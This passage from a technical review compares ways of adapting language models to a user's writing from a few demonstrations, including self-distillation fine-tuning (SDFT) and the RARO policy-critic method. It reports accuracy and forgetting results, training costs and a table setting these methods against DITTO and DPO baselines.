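where $c$ is the demonstration. The prompted model takes the place of the user's unknown distribution, on the assumption that it behaves like the policy the user wants. In their tool-use task, the assumption looked reasonable. The model found the right tool call in 42% of cases without a demonstration and in all cases with one. Its output distribution also stayed closer to the original model's than that of an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

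SDFT beat SFT on science questions by 4 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 7 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On three tasks, it was the only training method compared that learned the new task without significantly losing earlier abilities, which included solving HumanEval programming problems. This agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor*, by some of the same researchers, that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting.

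Another experiment trained a model that reasons before it answers on about 20,000 medical demonstrations containing only short answers. SFT lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened the responses, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning. A user who wants to personalise a reasoning model also has examples without reasoning, because their emails don't include the thoughts behind them.

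SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. The student also picked up phrases such as "Following the example", which make no sense without an example in the prompt. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss largely prevented this.

With only seven emails, the user could put them all in the teacher's prompt and train the student on many new requests. This would avoid training repeatedly on the same seven prompts, but the student could only become about as good as few-shot prompting. If the prompted teacher opens 40% of emails with "Quick one" and the user opens 60% that way, training brings the student to 40%. Self-distillation would therefore probably be a poor choice for Mistral 7B. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter model was also too weak a teacher, and SDFT did worse than SFT.

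A strong open model would be a better candidate, because it would no longer need the long prompt and would probably forget less. However, SDFT struggled when the model had to fundamentally change how it writes, as it might to adopt a voice far from a chat model's usual style. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test personal style or compare SDFT with DPO.

### A critic that learns with the model

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also starts from demonstrations without reasoning, but trains a critic to provide the reward. In its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), one language model is both the policy and the critic. The policy reasons and writes an answer, then the critic is given this answer and the expert's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The policy gets a reward when the critic picks the policy's answer as the expert's.

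Letting the critic declare a tie reduces the noise that arises when the policy has become nearly as good as the expert. The critic gets 1 point for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and, in one of the best settings, 0.55 for a tie. It therefore scores best on average by declaring a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. The policy then receives a steady partial reward instead of 0 or 1 at random.

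RARO also keeps training its critic on old answers, much as DITTO reuses old outputs in its replay comparisons. Without the old answers, the policy cycled through a few tricks that the critic had forgotten, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

Cai and colleagues included a baseline similar to SPIN and to DITTO's online comparisons. After SFT, the model was trained with three rounds of DPO, each ranking one new sample per question below the expert's answer. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, and how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

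| Task and model size | SFT | Repeated DPO | RARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% |
| Mathematics, 3B | 39.0% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 2.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Poetry, 3B | 2.3% | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% |

DPO lowered the mathematics score at every model size, even in its best round, which is the one the table shows. A likely reason is that SFT had trained the model to answer without reasoning, and the demonstrations contained no reasoning that DPO could train it to prefer. RARO's critic compares only the final answers, so the policy can develop whatever reasoning helps. Ranking demonstrations above samples is thus a weak way to teach a skill when the demonstrations leave out the steps.

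Poetry is closer to personal writing, but the results for DPO there were mixed. GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and how well they followed the prompt, not on whether they resembled one author's work. RARO's training was also less stable on poetry than on mathematics. With only seven emails, the critic could memorise them and identify the user's version every time, which would leave the policy with no useful reward.

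### Costs and evidence compared

Only the prompting methods have been compared directly with DITTO, and only few-shot prompting has been compared on the same model with published win rates. PARED and RARO include DPO baselines that rank demonstrations above samples, but neither baseline uses DITTO's full mixture of comparisons.

| Method | Demonstrations in the tests | Access to weights | Cost per user | What the tests measured | Head to head with DITTO |
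|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 7 per author, 4 per person in the user study | Yes | About 15 minutes on one A100, plus a small adapter | Closeness to the author, users' preferences | – |
| Few-shot prompting | The same as DITTO | No | Longer prompt for every request | The same as DITTO | Yes, on the same model and on stronger ones |
| TICL | 7, plus 2 for validation | No | Up to 28 attempts with explanations, then a much longer prompt | Closeness to the author | Yes, but on stronger models than DITTO's |
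| InverseRLignment | 25,600 and 42,700 | Yes, for SFT | SFT, a reward model and many samples per request | Harmlessness and helpfulness | No |
| PARED | 500 and 4,000 | Only for training, not for reranking | Reinforcement learning or 16 samples per request, plus a scoring model | General answer quality for two audiences | No; it and a similar DPO baseline each faced the original model |
| SDFT | About 20,000 in the medical task | Yes | About four times the training time of SFT | Accuracy on new tasks, retention of old abilities | No |
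| RARO | Large question sets | Yes | Reinforcement learning of policy and critic | Accuracy in mathematics and puzzles, quality of poems | No; it and a similar DPO baseline took the same tests |
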